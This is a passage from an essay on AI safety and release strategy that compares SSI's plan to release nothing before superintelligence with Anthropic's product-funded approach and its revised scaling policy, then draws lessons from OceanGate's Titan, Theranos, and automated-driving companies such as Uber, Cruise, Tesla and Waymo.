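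In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI. SSI expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). The size of the investment is uncertain. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* puts it at $5 billion, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, which is less than the sum of that investment and the $3 billion SSI had raised earlier.

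By late August SSI had more than 50 employees, and Globes reported that some investors were pressing for a product. One fund manager had said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, an investment firm with a stake in SSI, then said he had access to the most important model release of the year, but didn't name it. FutureSearch, however, gave an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026. SSI seems to have made no public release by early autumn. It also published no research in its first two years, so outsiders have had to judge it mostly by Sutskever's interviews.

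### Sutskever's second thoughts

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence. "Maybe," he answered. He still disliked the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs, and he liked the idea of coming out only when SSI was ready. But he might change the plan if superintelligence turned out to be far off. He also saw value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, because, he said, reading about AI is nothing like watching it do something.

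Patel then made an argument close to OpenAI's. He could not think of another engineering discipline that had made its product safer mostly by thinking about safety. Airplanes crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed failures and fixed them. The comparison with airplanes only partly holds, because AI designs change much faster.

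Sutskever said that he would release a superintelligence gradually even after a straight shot, and that the question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". This makes SSI's approach closer to OpenAI's than it first appears, but Yudkowsky's argument is about that first release. That release could be a very large step if SSI has found something new, or an ordinary one if other labs have already released something similar.

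He imagines the finished system as "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error during deployment. Tests before release therefore could not cover the abilities it gained later. Patel added that copies of such a model could combine what each had learned, which people cannot do, so the system might become superintelligent after its release.

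Later in the interview, Sutskever said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". He argued that most people, including most who work on AI, cannot imagine systems very different from those they see every day, so developers have to show them such systems. He hedged about whether this would change SSI's plans.

He also predicted that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once their systems felt powerful, and that fierce competitors would start to cooperate. OpenAI's tighter controls in 2026 and the two labs' matching pledges on independent evaluators fit these predictions fairly well. But some of the failures that preceded these changes occurred in tests, so the labs' staff could become alarmed without a public release.

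### Anthropic's case for having customers

Anthropic also delayed releasing its first model. It finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic said it had held Claude back because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

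Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, and the public probably got its first popular chatbot about half a year later than it might have. The value of the delay is hard to judge. It gave the labs' researchers more time, but it did little to help society prepare, because few people outside the labs knew there was anything to prepare for.

In the same statement, Anthropic argues for building frontier models. Some safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, and some safety methods, such as having a model criticize its own answers, work only on capable ones. Researchers who want to study these problems therefore need frontier models, which are extremely expensive to train. Selling the models can pay for training them, and Anthropic also expects commercial success to give it more influence over policy and industry practices.

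The claim that some problems appear late is plausible, and Yudkowsky makes a similar one, although he concludes that nobody should build such systems. The argument that researchers who need frontier models must own them is weaker. Outside researchers can study a model they didn't train if its developer gives them enough access, as the labs are starting to do. Anthropic can reply that this access depends on the developer's permission, and that people who only study finished models cannot change how they are trained.

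The plan has raised a great deal of money. Anthropic's annualized revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. By May 2026 the company put it at more than $47 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment platform Augment, uses $47 billion as the company's stated rate. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports sales of $11.6 billion from April to June, or about $46 billion a year, which supports that figure. Actual yearly revenue was lower because sales grew so fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025.

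Customers have paid for much more of Anthropic's work than investors have. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it, and that revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On these figures, Anthropic has used about $10 billion of investors' money since it was founded and has received about $38 billion from customers since the start of 2023. The totals do not show how much of this money went to safety research, which the revenue was meant to fund.

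### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic matched levels of dangerous capability with required safeguards and promised to pause training or delay deployment if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Under it, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. The new version relies instead on published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of the company's models.

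Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Its rivals would continue, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do frontier safety research. Anthropic added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they did little to persuade others. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and it doubted that any company acting alone could provide the strongest safeguards in the old policy.

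This argument is reasonable for a company in a close race, where pausing alone might barely delay the most dangerous models. But every lab in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause. The old promise was also valuable because Anthropic made it before it had much revenue to lose. A company that waits until it faces the choice to judge whether a pause is worthwhile will have customers waiting and a rival about to release.

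Anthropic argues that the whole industry should slow down together. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination between companies and between countries. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, Amodei then wrote a second essay that sets out five things AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has already taken on its own. The company also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It can still choose to pause development, but it is no longer obliged to, so outsiders cannot hold it to a rule if it decides to go on.

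### The two plans compared

| | No product (SSI) | Products (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | No customers or launch dates, but investors expect an eventual return | Customers can switch to a rival, and computing contracts must be paid |
| Feedback from users | None until the first release | Continuous, from thousands of businesses |
| Public warning | Mostly interviews | People can try the models and see what they do |
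| Money for computing | Whatever investors will supply, a reported $7 billion or so by August 2026 | $16.8 billion in revenue in one quarter, and far more from investors |
| Outside scrutiny | Almost nothing for outsiders to examine | Outside users, published test results and a stock market filing |

Anthropic does better in four of the five rows. The comparison is closer than that count suggests, because the factor in the first row may determine whether a company acts on what it learns in the others.

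### What a silent lab gives up

SSI has no users to find the problems its tests missed. Its best reply is that other labs already provide much of the benefit of early release. The public can get used to AI by using ChatGPT and Claude, and SSI can read about its rivals' mistakes. A small company that publishes nothing also gives its competitors fewer ideas to copy.

That reply works only if SSI's system resembles the others. Sutskever thinks today's models generalize far worse than people do, and SSI says it is doing something different. The more its system differs from ChatGPT, the less SSI can learn from ChatGPT's faults. If the system turns out to be much like its rivals, those lessons will apply, but SSI will have had less reason to build it separately.

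A laboratory also needs money more than SSI suggests. Sutskever told Patel that SSI's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because other companies spend heavily on serving customers, sales staff and product features. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that OpenAI divides its money among many projects, and that proving a new idea takes little computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition system he helped build in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. He conceded that more computing power helps in building the best possible system, and eight months later SSI made its deal with Nvidia.

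Sutskever did not yet know how SSI would make money, and expected the answer to "reveal itself". Without sales, the company has to keep persuading investors in some other way, and at first his reputation was enough. If investors begin to want evidence, SSI could face pressure to produce an impressive demonstration, much like the pressure to meet a launch date.

### What a lab with customers takes on

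Anthropic has promised to buy computing power years in advance. The Indian Express cites a tally of up to $807 billion over the coming decade, although some agreements are conditional. That averages about $81 billion a year, while sales at the third-quarter rate would bring in $67 billion a year, so the company has to keep growing to meet those costs from revenue. Under one agreement, it will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. CNA notes that Anthropic must make many such payments regardless of how much capacity it uses.

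Customers also put pressure on labs. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter to 45% over three months, still fast for almost any company. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If users switch labs that readily, a lab that holds back its best model for safety reasons should expect to lose some of them.

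These sums also support Anthropic's side. If it delayed a new model by three months, it would owe SpaceX about $9 billion for that period, but it would still earn money from its existing models and could draw on its $131 billion. A rich lab can therefore afford a delay that a poor one could not, if its leaders are willing to wait.

Anthropic has tried to protect those leaders from shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board. The seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors, so outside investors could not force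 a release by outvoting them.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and he thinks the trust looks more like a good corporate governance body than an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In 2022 Anthropic had held back a chatbot to avoid speeding up the field.

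Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Securities law gives the company a strong reason not to mislead readers of the filing, and SSI has never given the public such a disclosure. But the law requires Anthropic to describe risks to investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about risks to everyone else. He proposes a second prospectus for the public.

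Anthropic's strongest reply to this is that frontier AI will exist whether or not it takes part, so it is better to have careful people among the leaders. The argument depends on how differently they behave when caution requires a large sacrifice. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, it gave up a head start but almost no existing business. A harder test would be whether it holds back a finished model that its own staff consider too risky to release when a competitor is already selling one just as capable.

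## OceanGate and Theranos: founders who treated safety rules as obstacles

Frontier AI labs largely choose which outsiders may check their work. OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, and Theranos, which sold blood tests, worked in fields with established checks and avoided them. Their records are useful for judging whether safety rules only slow newcomers down or reflect lessons that newcomers haven't learned.

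### A submersible without a certificate

Shipowners usually pay an independent body, called a classification society, to check a vessel's design, watch its construction and inspect it in service. A vessel that passes is "classed". In slides for a scientific committee, OceanGate (2019) listed its submersible Antipodes, which could dive to 305 meters, as classed. But it never had its later submersible, Titan, classed, even though Titan was meant to carry people to about 3,800 meters in a hull made largely of carbon fiber.

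OceanGate defended this decision in a blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019). It accepted that class standards have value but argued that they cannot ensure safety, partly because operators' mistakes cause most accidents. Its main complaint was that approval could take years because the classification societies had no standards for such a new design. In a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner, the company called explaining every innovation to outsiders before real-world testing "anathema to rapid innovation".

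OceanGate was right that old standards may not suit a new material. But the lack of standards meant that nobody knew how many deep dives such a hull could survive, which was a reason to test it for longer without people inside. Cost may have mattered too. Travel Tomorrow reports that David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, claimed in court documents that the company was "unwilling to pay" for testing.

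### The warnings of 2018

Lochridge inspected Titan in January 2018 and reported several safety problems. He wanted non-destructive testing, such as an ultrasound scan, which can find gaps between layers of carbon fiber without cutting into the hull. Outside reported that he also urged OceanGate to have the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, inspect and certify the vessel. OceanGate fired him. In a later lawsuit, the company argued that he was not an engineer and that it had not hired him to do engineering work on Titan.

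Engineers had similar worries. That March, members of the Marine Technology Society's submersibles committee drafted a letter warning Stockton Rush, OceanGate's founder and chief executive, that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe. They asked him to have an independent body review and witness tests of a prototype. The society did not formally send the letter, but a committee member shared a draft with OceanGate. According to the society's *Message From MTS Leadership* (2023), Rush and the committee's chair discussed the technical points and "agreed to disagree". Dockwalk reported that Boeing and a University of Washington laboratory also stopped working with OceanGate when it did not follow their recommendations on testing and safety.

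Lochridge took his concerns to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints. OSHA did not investigate in time and coordinated poorly with the Coast Guard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that earlier intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its *Titanic* trips.

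### From dive 80 to dive 88

OceanGate retired Titan's first carbon fiber hull in 2019 because of damage and built another. The company relied on acoustic sensors and strain gauges to warn the pilot if the hull began to fail. In July 2022, as Titan came up from dive 80, the people aboard heard a loud bang. Rush thought the hull had shifted in its frame. The strain readings changed after that dive, but OceanGate kept using the vessel.

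A few months later Rush told a technology conference, "If you're not breaking things, you're not innovating", as quoted in IMarEST's *Titan tragedy investigation set to change industry*. The company stored Titan in Newfoundland over the winter without protecting it from the weather or doing preventive maintenance on the hull.

On June 18, 2023, Rush piloted dive 88 with four other people aboard. At 10:47:02, at a depth of 3,341 meters, the crew reported by text message that they had dropped two weights, a normal step to slow the descent. About seven seconds later, the hull imploded under a pressure of roughly 4,930 pounds per square inch, killing everyone inside instantly.

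The Coast Guard's Marine Board considered the deaths preventable and mainly blamed OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practices for safety, testing and maintenance. The hull had construction flaws, and the company had not determined how many dives the hull could withstand. OceanGate also relied too heavily on its monitoring system without properly analyzing the data. It fired senior staff and used the threat of dismissal to discourage others from raising safety concerns.

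The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal investigator, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. It found that OceanGate's "inadequate engineering process" had failed to establish the hull's strength and durability (quoted by NDTV). The layers of carbon fiber had started to separate, and the hull eventually buckled. *Engineering Was Flawed for Titan, NTSB Decides* (Newser, 2025) reports that the NTSB traced damage to dives 80 and 82, with further deterioration until dive 88. *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that OceanGate did not know the hull was damaged. This is consistent with the Coast Guard's criticism, because OceanGate had the sensor data but did not work out what it meant.

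The investigators could not determine exactly where the failure began. According to the maritime news site gCaptain, they thought it likely began in either the glued joint between the front dome and its titanium segment or the carbon fiber near the front of the hull.

### What the Edison could do

Theranos promised fast, accurate and cheap laboratory tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and ran it until 2018, working for several of those years with its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) describes how far the technology fell short.

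Theranos developed 300 tests for small blood samples, but it ran only 12 of them on the Edison, the one Theranos device ever used for patients. It ran other tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. Former employees testified that the Edison consistently failed quality checks and that Holmes and Balwani dismissed their concerns.

Visitors, including investors, sat in a room with a Theranos device that appeared to be testing their blood. The device was running a "null protocol", and staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines. Holmes also put drug companies' logos on favorable reports about the technology, although those companies had not validated it. One investor received documents projecting a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015, but Theranos reported less than $2 million in total income to the tax authorities for that year.

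Erika Cheung, who worked in Theranos's laboratory from 2013 to 2014, testified that staff removed data points by hand. She also said that, while she was there, the company gave regulators results from established methods instead of the Edison. According to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*, she agreed under cross-examination that unresolved quality-control failures prevented the laboratory from releasing patients' results, but maintained that practice sometimes differed from the written procedures.

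### The gap for laboratory-developed tests

Theranos could sell these tests because two federal agencies split oversight of them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories. For decades it generally did not enforce its review requirements on laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees the laboratories, including their staff and quality control, but does not approve each new test before patients receive it.

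The exemption made sense for a hospital that devised a simple test for its own patients. Theranos used it while selling tests through Walgreens pharmacies from 2013. The exemption had limits. G2 Intelligence's *CMS Issues Deficiency Letter to Theranos* (2016) reported that the FDA held the company's tiny blood container to be a medical device. Theranos obtained FDA clearance for one test, for herpes, in July 2015, and could have sought approval for more.

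The wider gap in oversight remains. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out its lenient treatment of laboratory-developed tests, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the agency withdrew it that September. Laboratories had argued that FDA review would make useful tests slower and more expensive to develop, particularly for rare diseases. Those burdens are real, and the Theranos case does not show that every small laboratory should bear them.

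CMS inspected Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, without warning in late 2015, after Cheung had complained and news reports had questioned the technology. It completed the inspection on December 23. On January 25, 2016, it told the company that problems in its blood-cell and clotting tests put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the agency's term for a situation likely to cause serious injury, harm or death, as KQED explained. In March, CMS rejected the company's evidence that it had fixed the problems, according to Dark Daily (2016). It later revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

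In 2016 Theranos voided every patient result from the Edison. The trial judge found that it had not done so voluntarily, and the appeals court agreed. Voiding the results could not reverse decisions that patients had already made because of them. One patient had received a false positive HIV result, and another a wrong result about her pregnancy.

### The verdicts and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with defrauding both investors and patients, and a separate jury tried each of them in 2021 and 2022.

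| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Convicted | Convicted |
| Six counts of wire fraud against investors | Convicted on three; the jury could not agree on three | Convicted on all six |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Acquitted | Convicted |
| Four counts of wire fraud against patients | Acquitted on three; prosecutors dropped one | Convicted on all four |

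The jury that acquitted Holmes of defrauding patients had to decide whether prosecutors had proved that she did so, not whether the tests worked. It was Balwani who had overseen the patient laboratory.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions and an order to repay $452 million to 12 investors. In March 2026 the trial judge cut Holmes's sentence from 11¼ years to 10¼ under a new guideline for defendants who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". Unlike patients, investors in the two funding rounds at issue had declared that they could afford to lose everything. The judge noted the investors' declarations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026).

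Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 and to be free in February 2030, according to Faheid (2026), *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*. She has also asked President Trump to shorten her sentence, a request that was still pending in autumn 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Early Prison Release After Trump Plea*.

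### How closely they followed the startup method

OceanGate iterated by building scale models and two full-sized hulls, diving repeatedly and collecting data, but it skipped the step in Ries's loop where a company learns from its measurements. IMVU, which ran a website of animated characters, had a stricter rule that halted changes until someone had explained a fault. Under that rule, OceanGate would have kept its Titan submersible ashore after dive 80.

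Following the loop properly would have helped, but Titan would still have been a poor subject for trial and error. Unlike a web page's code, which doesn't wear out with use, a hull can weaken with each deep dive, so past success was poor evidence about the next dive. Even if Titan had made its first 87 dives in one hull, all equally deep and with no wear, that record would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.4% per dive.

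The monitoring system also could not reliably have saved the crew. On the last dive, Titan was sinking at 33 meters a minute. At a similar speed, climbing back from 3,346 meters would take about 100 minutes, and each minute would relieve only about 1% of the pressure. The system therefore had to detect damage long before the hull failed, and OceanGate had never shown that it could.

Rush risked his own life by piloting Titan himself, the kind of personal stake that founders sometimes argue will keep them careful. His presence aboard suggests that he believed in the submersible, and it may have reassured his passengers. But the Coast Guard found that he had misrepresented Titan's safety margins to passengers and regulators, so the passengers could not give informed consent to the risk.

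Theranos is a difficult case for defenders of the lean startup. The method depends on honest measurement, which rules out faking demonstrations to investors and dismissing failed quality checks, but Ries approves of some pretense toward customers. In what he calls "Wizard of Oz" testing, customers think they are using a finished product while employees do its work by hand. Dropbox's video also showed software that was not ready.

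The harm a pretense can do depends on what people do because they believe it. Dropbox's viewers joined a waiting list, and a customer whose question an employee secretly answers still gets an answer. Theranos's investors handed over money because they thought its device worked, and patients could make medical decisions based on its results. Ries's method needs an additional rule for such products, because a company cannot learn from its sales whether a blood test is accurate, and most patients cannot tell without paying for a second test elsewhere.

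### A certified newcomer

Two notorious failures cannot show how often companies fail when they avoid certification. If 20 founders skip an outside check and one of them kills someone, that one becomes famous and few people hear about the other 19. Business writers create the opposite bias by celebrating founders who ignored the rules and succeeded. A fair comparison would need the results of all these companies, as well as those that never launched because certification was too expensive.

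Federal inspectors found hematology deficiencies in 95 of more than 17,000 American laboratories, or about 0.6%, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. That makes Theranos unusual among laboratories, but most of them were not startups with a new device. The Coast Guard partly credits established deep-sea practices for the strong safety record of commercial submersibles, but that record does not show how much is due to the rules and how much to experienced crews and familiar materials.

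Triton Submarines, a Florida company founded in the late 2000s, is a closer comparison. It built a two-person submersible called *Limiting Factor* for the explorer Victor Vescovo. The titanium hull passed tests in a pressure chamber before the submersible carried people to the deepest part of the ocean, nearly three times as deep as the *Titanic* wreck. In 2019, the same year OceanGate published its complaint about slow approval, the classification society DNV GL certified *Limiting Factor* for repeated dives to any depth. One of DNV GL's specialists rode to the bottom in it.

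Triton got a new kind of deep-sea vessel certified as a young company, but OceanGate might not have been able to do so with carbon fiber, or at a price its customers would pay. Certification might have ended the Titan project, and Wildavsky would count the loss of a possibly useful technology as a harm. But much of the delay OceanGate complained about was the time needed to find out how long its hull would last.

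We cannot infer from these histories how dangerous AI is, or that AI labs conceal results as Theranos did. AI developers also have less existing knowledge to draw on. OceanGate could have consulted people with decades of experience building deep-sea vessels, and Theranos could compare its results with those of standard machines. AI developers have no comparable way to check whether a model is aligned, so rules for AI will be based on fewer lessons, and some will be guesses.

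Some of the missing precautions would still work for AI, because they don't require a full understanding of the technology. A lab can show outsiders its raw test results, a step that would have exposed the Edison's failures much sooner. It can also decide in advance to stop after an unexplained warning and to resume only when someone without a stake in the schedule accepts the explanation. Regulators can check whether an exemption still suits the companies using it. An AI law that applies only at public release could leave a gap for models used inside a lab, much like the one Theranos used.

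## Automated driving: one technology developed in both ways

Automated cars allow a closer comparison than submersibles or blood tests because several companies built similar machines within a few years of each other and released them differently. Uber, Cruise and Waymo fitted ordinary cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and ran them on American city streets. Tesla relied mainly on cameras and sold its software to customers. The comparison is still imperfect. Waymo began in 2009 as a well-funded Google project, so its release policy is only one possible reason for its results.

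### Uber's 50,000 trips

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in automated Volvos in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. It argued that it needed no permit because a person sat behind the wheel. One of the cars drove through a red light on the first day. A week later the state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require companies to apply before testing.

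On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
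| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but does not predict that she will enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a programmed one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
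| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a crash after the pause, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

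Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so operators can become less attentive as an automated system improves. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It rarely reviewed the videos of its operators, although its reviews had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

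Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them for this with motorized dummies. Uber knew about the danger but had not designed its software to handle it. As with OceanGate's strain gauges, collecting more data would not have helped unless someone was responsible for acting on it. Uber's automated-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that field.

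Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority". The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. It described automated driving as an iterative process in which developers should expect failures. It did not object to iteration itself, but because failures were to be expected, it wanted several independent protections in any car on a public road.

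Uber added such protections within nine months. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second operator back in each car, and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also reprogrammed the software to expect pedestrians anywhere on the road. Uber could probably have done most of this before the crash, since none of it required a scientific breakthrough.

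### What Cruise did not tell regulators

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise had published a study of its safety, but the blog Safe Autonomy pointed out that about 5 million miles of driving was too little to measure the risk of death well, since deaths occur about once every 100 million miles in that city. The blog also objected that Cruise emphasized crashes in which its cars were at fault, because a good driver also avoids crashes that would have been someone else's fault.

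On October 2 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and followed its normal procedure of pulling over while the woman was still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

Cruise employees met regulators the next day. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that the employees had tried to show the full video, but poor internet connections interrupted it, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. That December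 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software about five weeks after the crash, but it could not repair its relationship with regulators as quickly. When a company learns by releasing a product in steps, regulators have to decide after each accident whether it may continue, and they can't do that if they doubt its account of what happened.

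### Tesla's customers as monitors

In 2015 Tesla introduced Autopilot, which steers and keeps a safe distance but needs constant supervision. In October 2020 the company began letting selected customers try a more ambitious version on city streets. These customers did much the same job as Uber's operators, who had at least three weeks of training.

This gave Tesla data from far more cars than a test fleet could include, and the company could send a correction to all of them over the internet. In 2022 it removed a setting that let cars roll slowly through stop signs. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The following April the federal regulator began investigating whether the recall's software update had worked, because crashes had continued. The NTSB had already identified driver inattention and overreliance on automation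 in Tesla crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

Another crash, in Florida in 2019, led to a verdict against the company. A driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator. His Tesla went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her companion. Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame and had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned Tesla one third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

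Defenders of early release can cite the verdict as an example of the law making a company pay for harm to outsiders. But it came six years after the crash, and Tesla kept selling the product in the meantime.

Tesla was more cautious with its robotaxis. It began the service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said some cars had begun carrying passengers without an employee on board. Tesla has asked the federal regulator to keep its descriptions of crashes confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare the service with Waymo's.

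### Waymo's slower route

Google also tried a system that needed human supervision. In 2013, five years before the Tempe crash, it lent cars to employees for highway driving and told them to watch the road. Cameras recorded some of them using their phones, putting on makeup and even napping. Uber's plan had the same weakness, but Google abandoned the idea after its trial and decided to build cars that needed no human monitor.

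The project became a company called Waymo in 2016 and opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. In San Francisco, Waymo tested cars with specialists at the wheel before offering driverless rides, first to employees, then to selected members of the public, and finally to everyone. In 2023 it published its approach to safety cases. Under this approach, Waymo looks for hazards in the car's equipment, the software's driving and daily operations. It sets criteria that the evidence must meet before a launch and updates the case as the service changes. Waymo judges most of this evidence itself, although California also requires permits.

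Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all Waymo employees, analyzed the company's first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. They reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or about three crashes in total. A count of three is consistent, by a standard calculation, with a true rate between about 0.09 and 1.2 per million miles.

The fleet has since driven more than 220 million driverless miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, according to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*. The second figure is probably less certain, since serious injuries are rarer. Waymo calculated both figures itself, but a peer-reviewed study with the reinsurer Swiss Re found similar reductions in injury claims. Researchers outside the company have also found lower crash rates.

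Waymo has also had failures. It has recalled its software several times, including after its cars hit a utility pole, gates and chains. In Austin, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and some did so even after an update intended to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, and federal agencies opened investigations. The next month, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A low average crash rate is not enough to dismiss such cases, because a car can be safer overall but more dangerous to a particular group, such as children getting off a bus.

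Waymo and Uber both iterated, so Waymo's record does not show that caution works and iteration fails. Waymo differed from Uber mainly in what it required before exposing more people to its cars, and in changing its plans after a warning.

### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109, by the 3/*n* rule for clean test records). A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far. In practice, automated cars will have some fatal crashes, and measuring their death rate or comparing it with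 the human rate will then take much longer.

| What the company wants to show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The actual rate, to within 20%, if it is similar to that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

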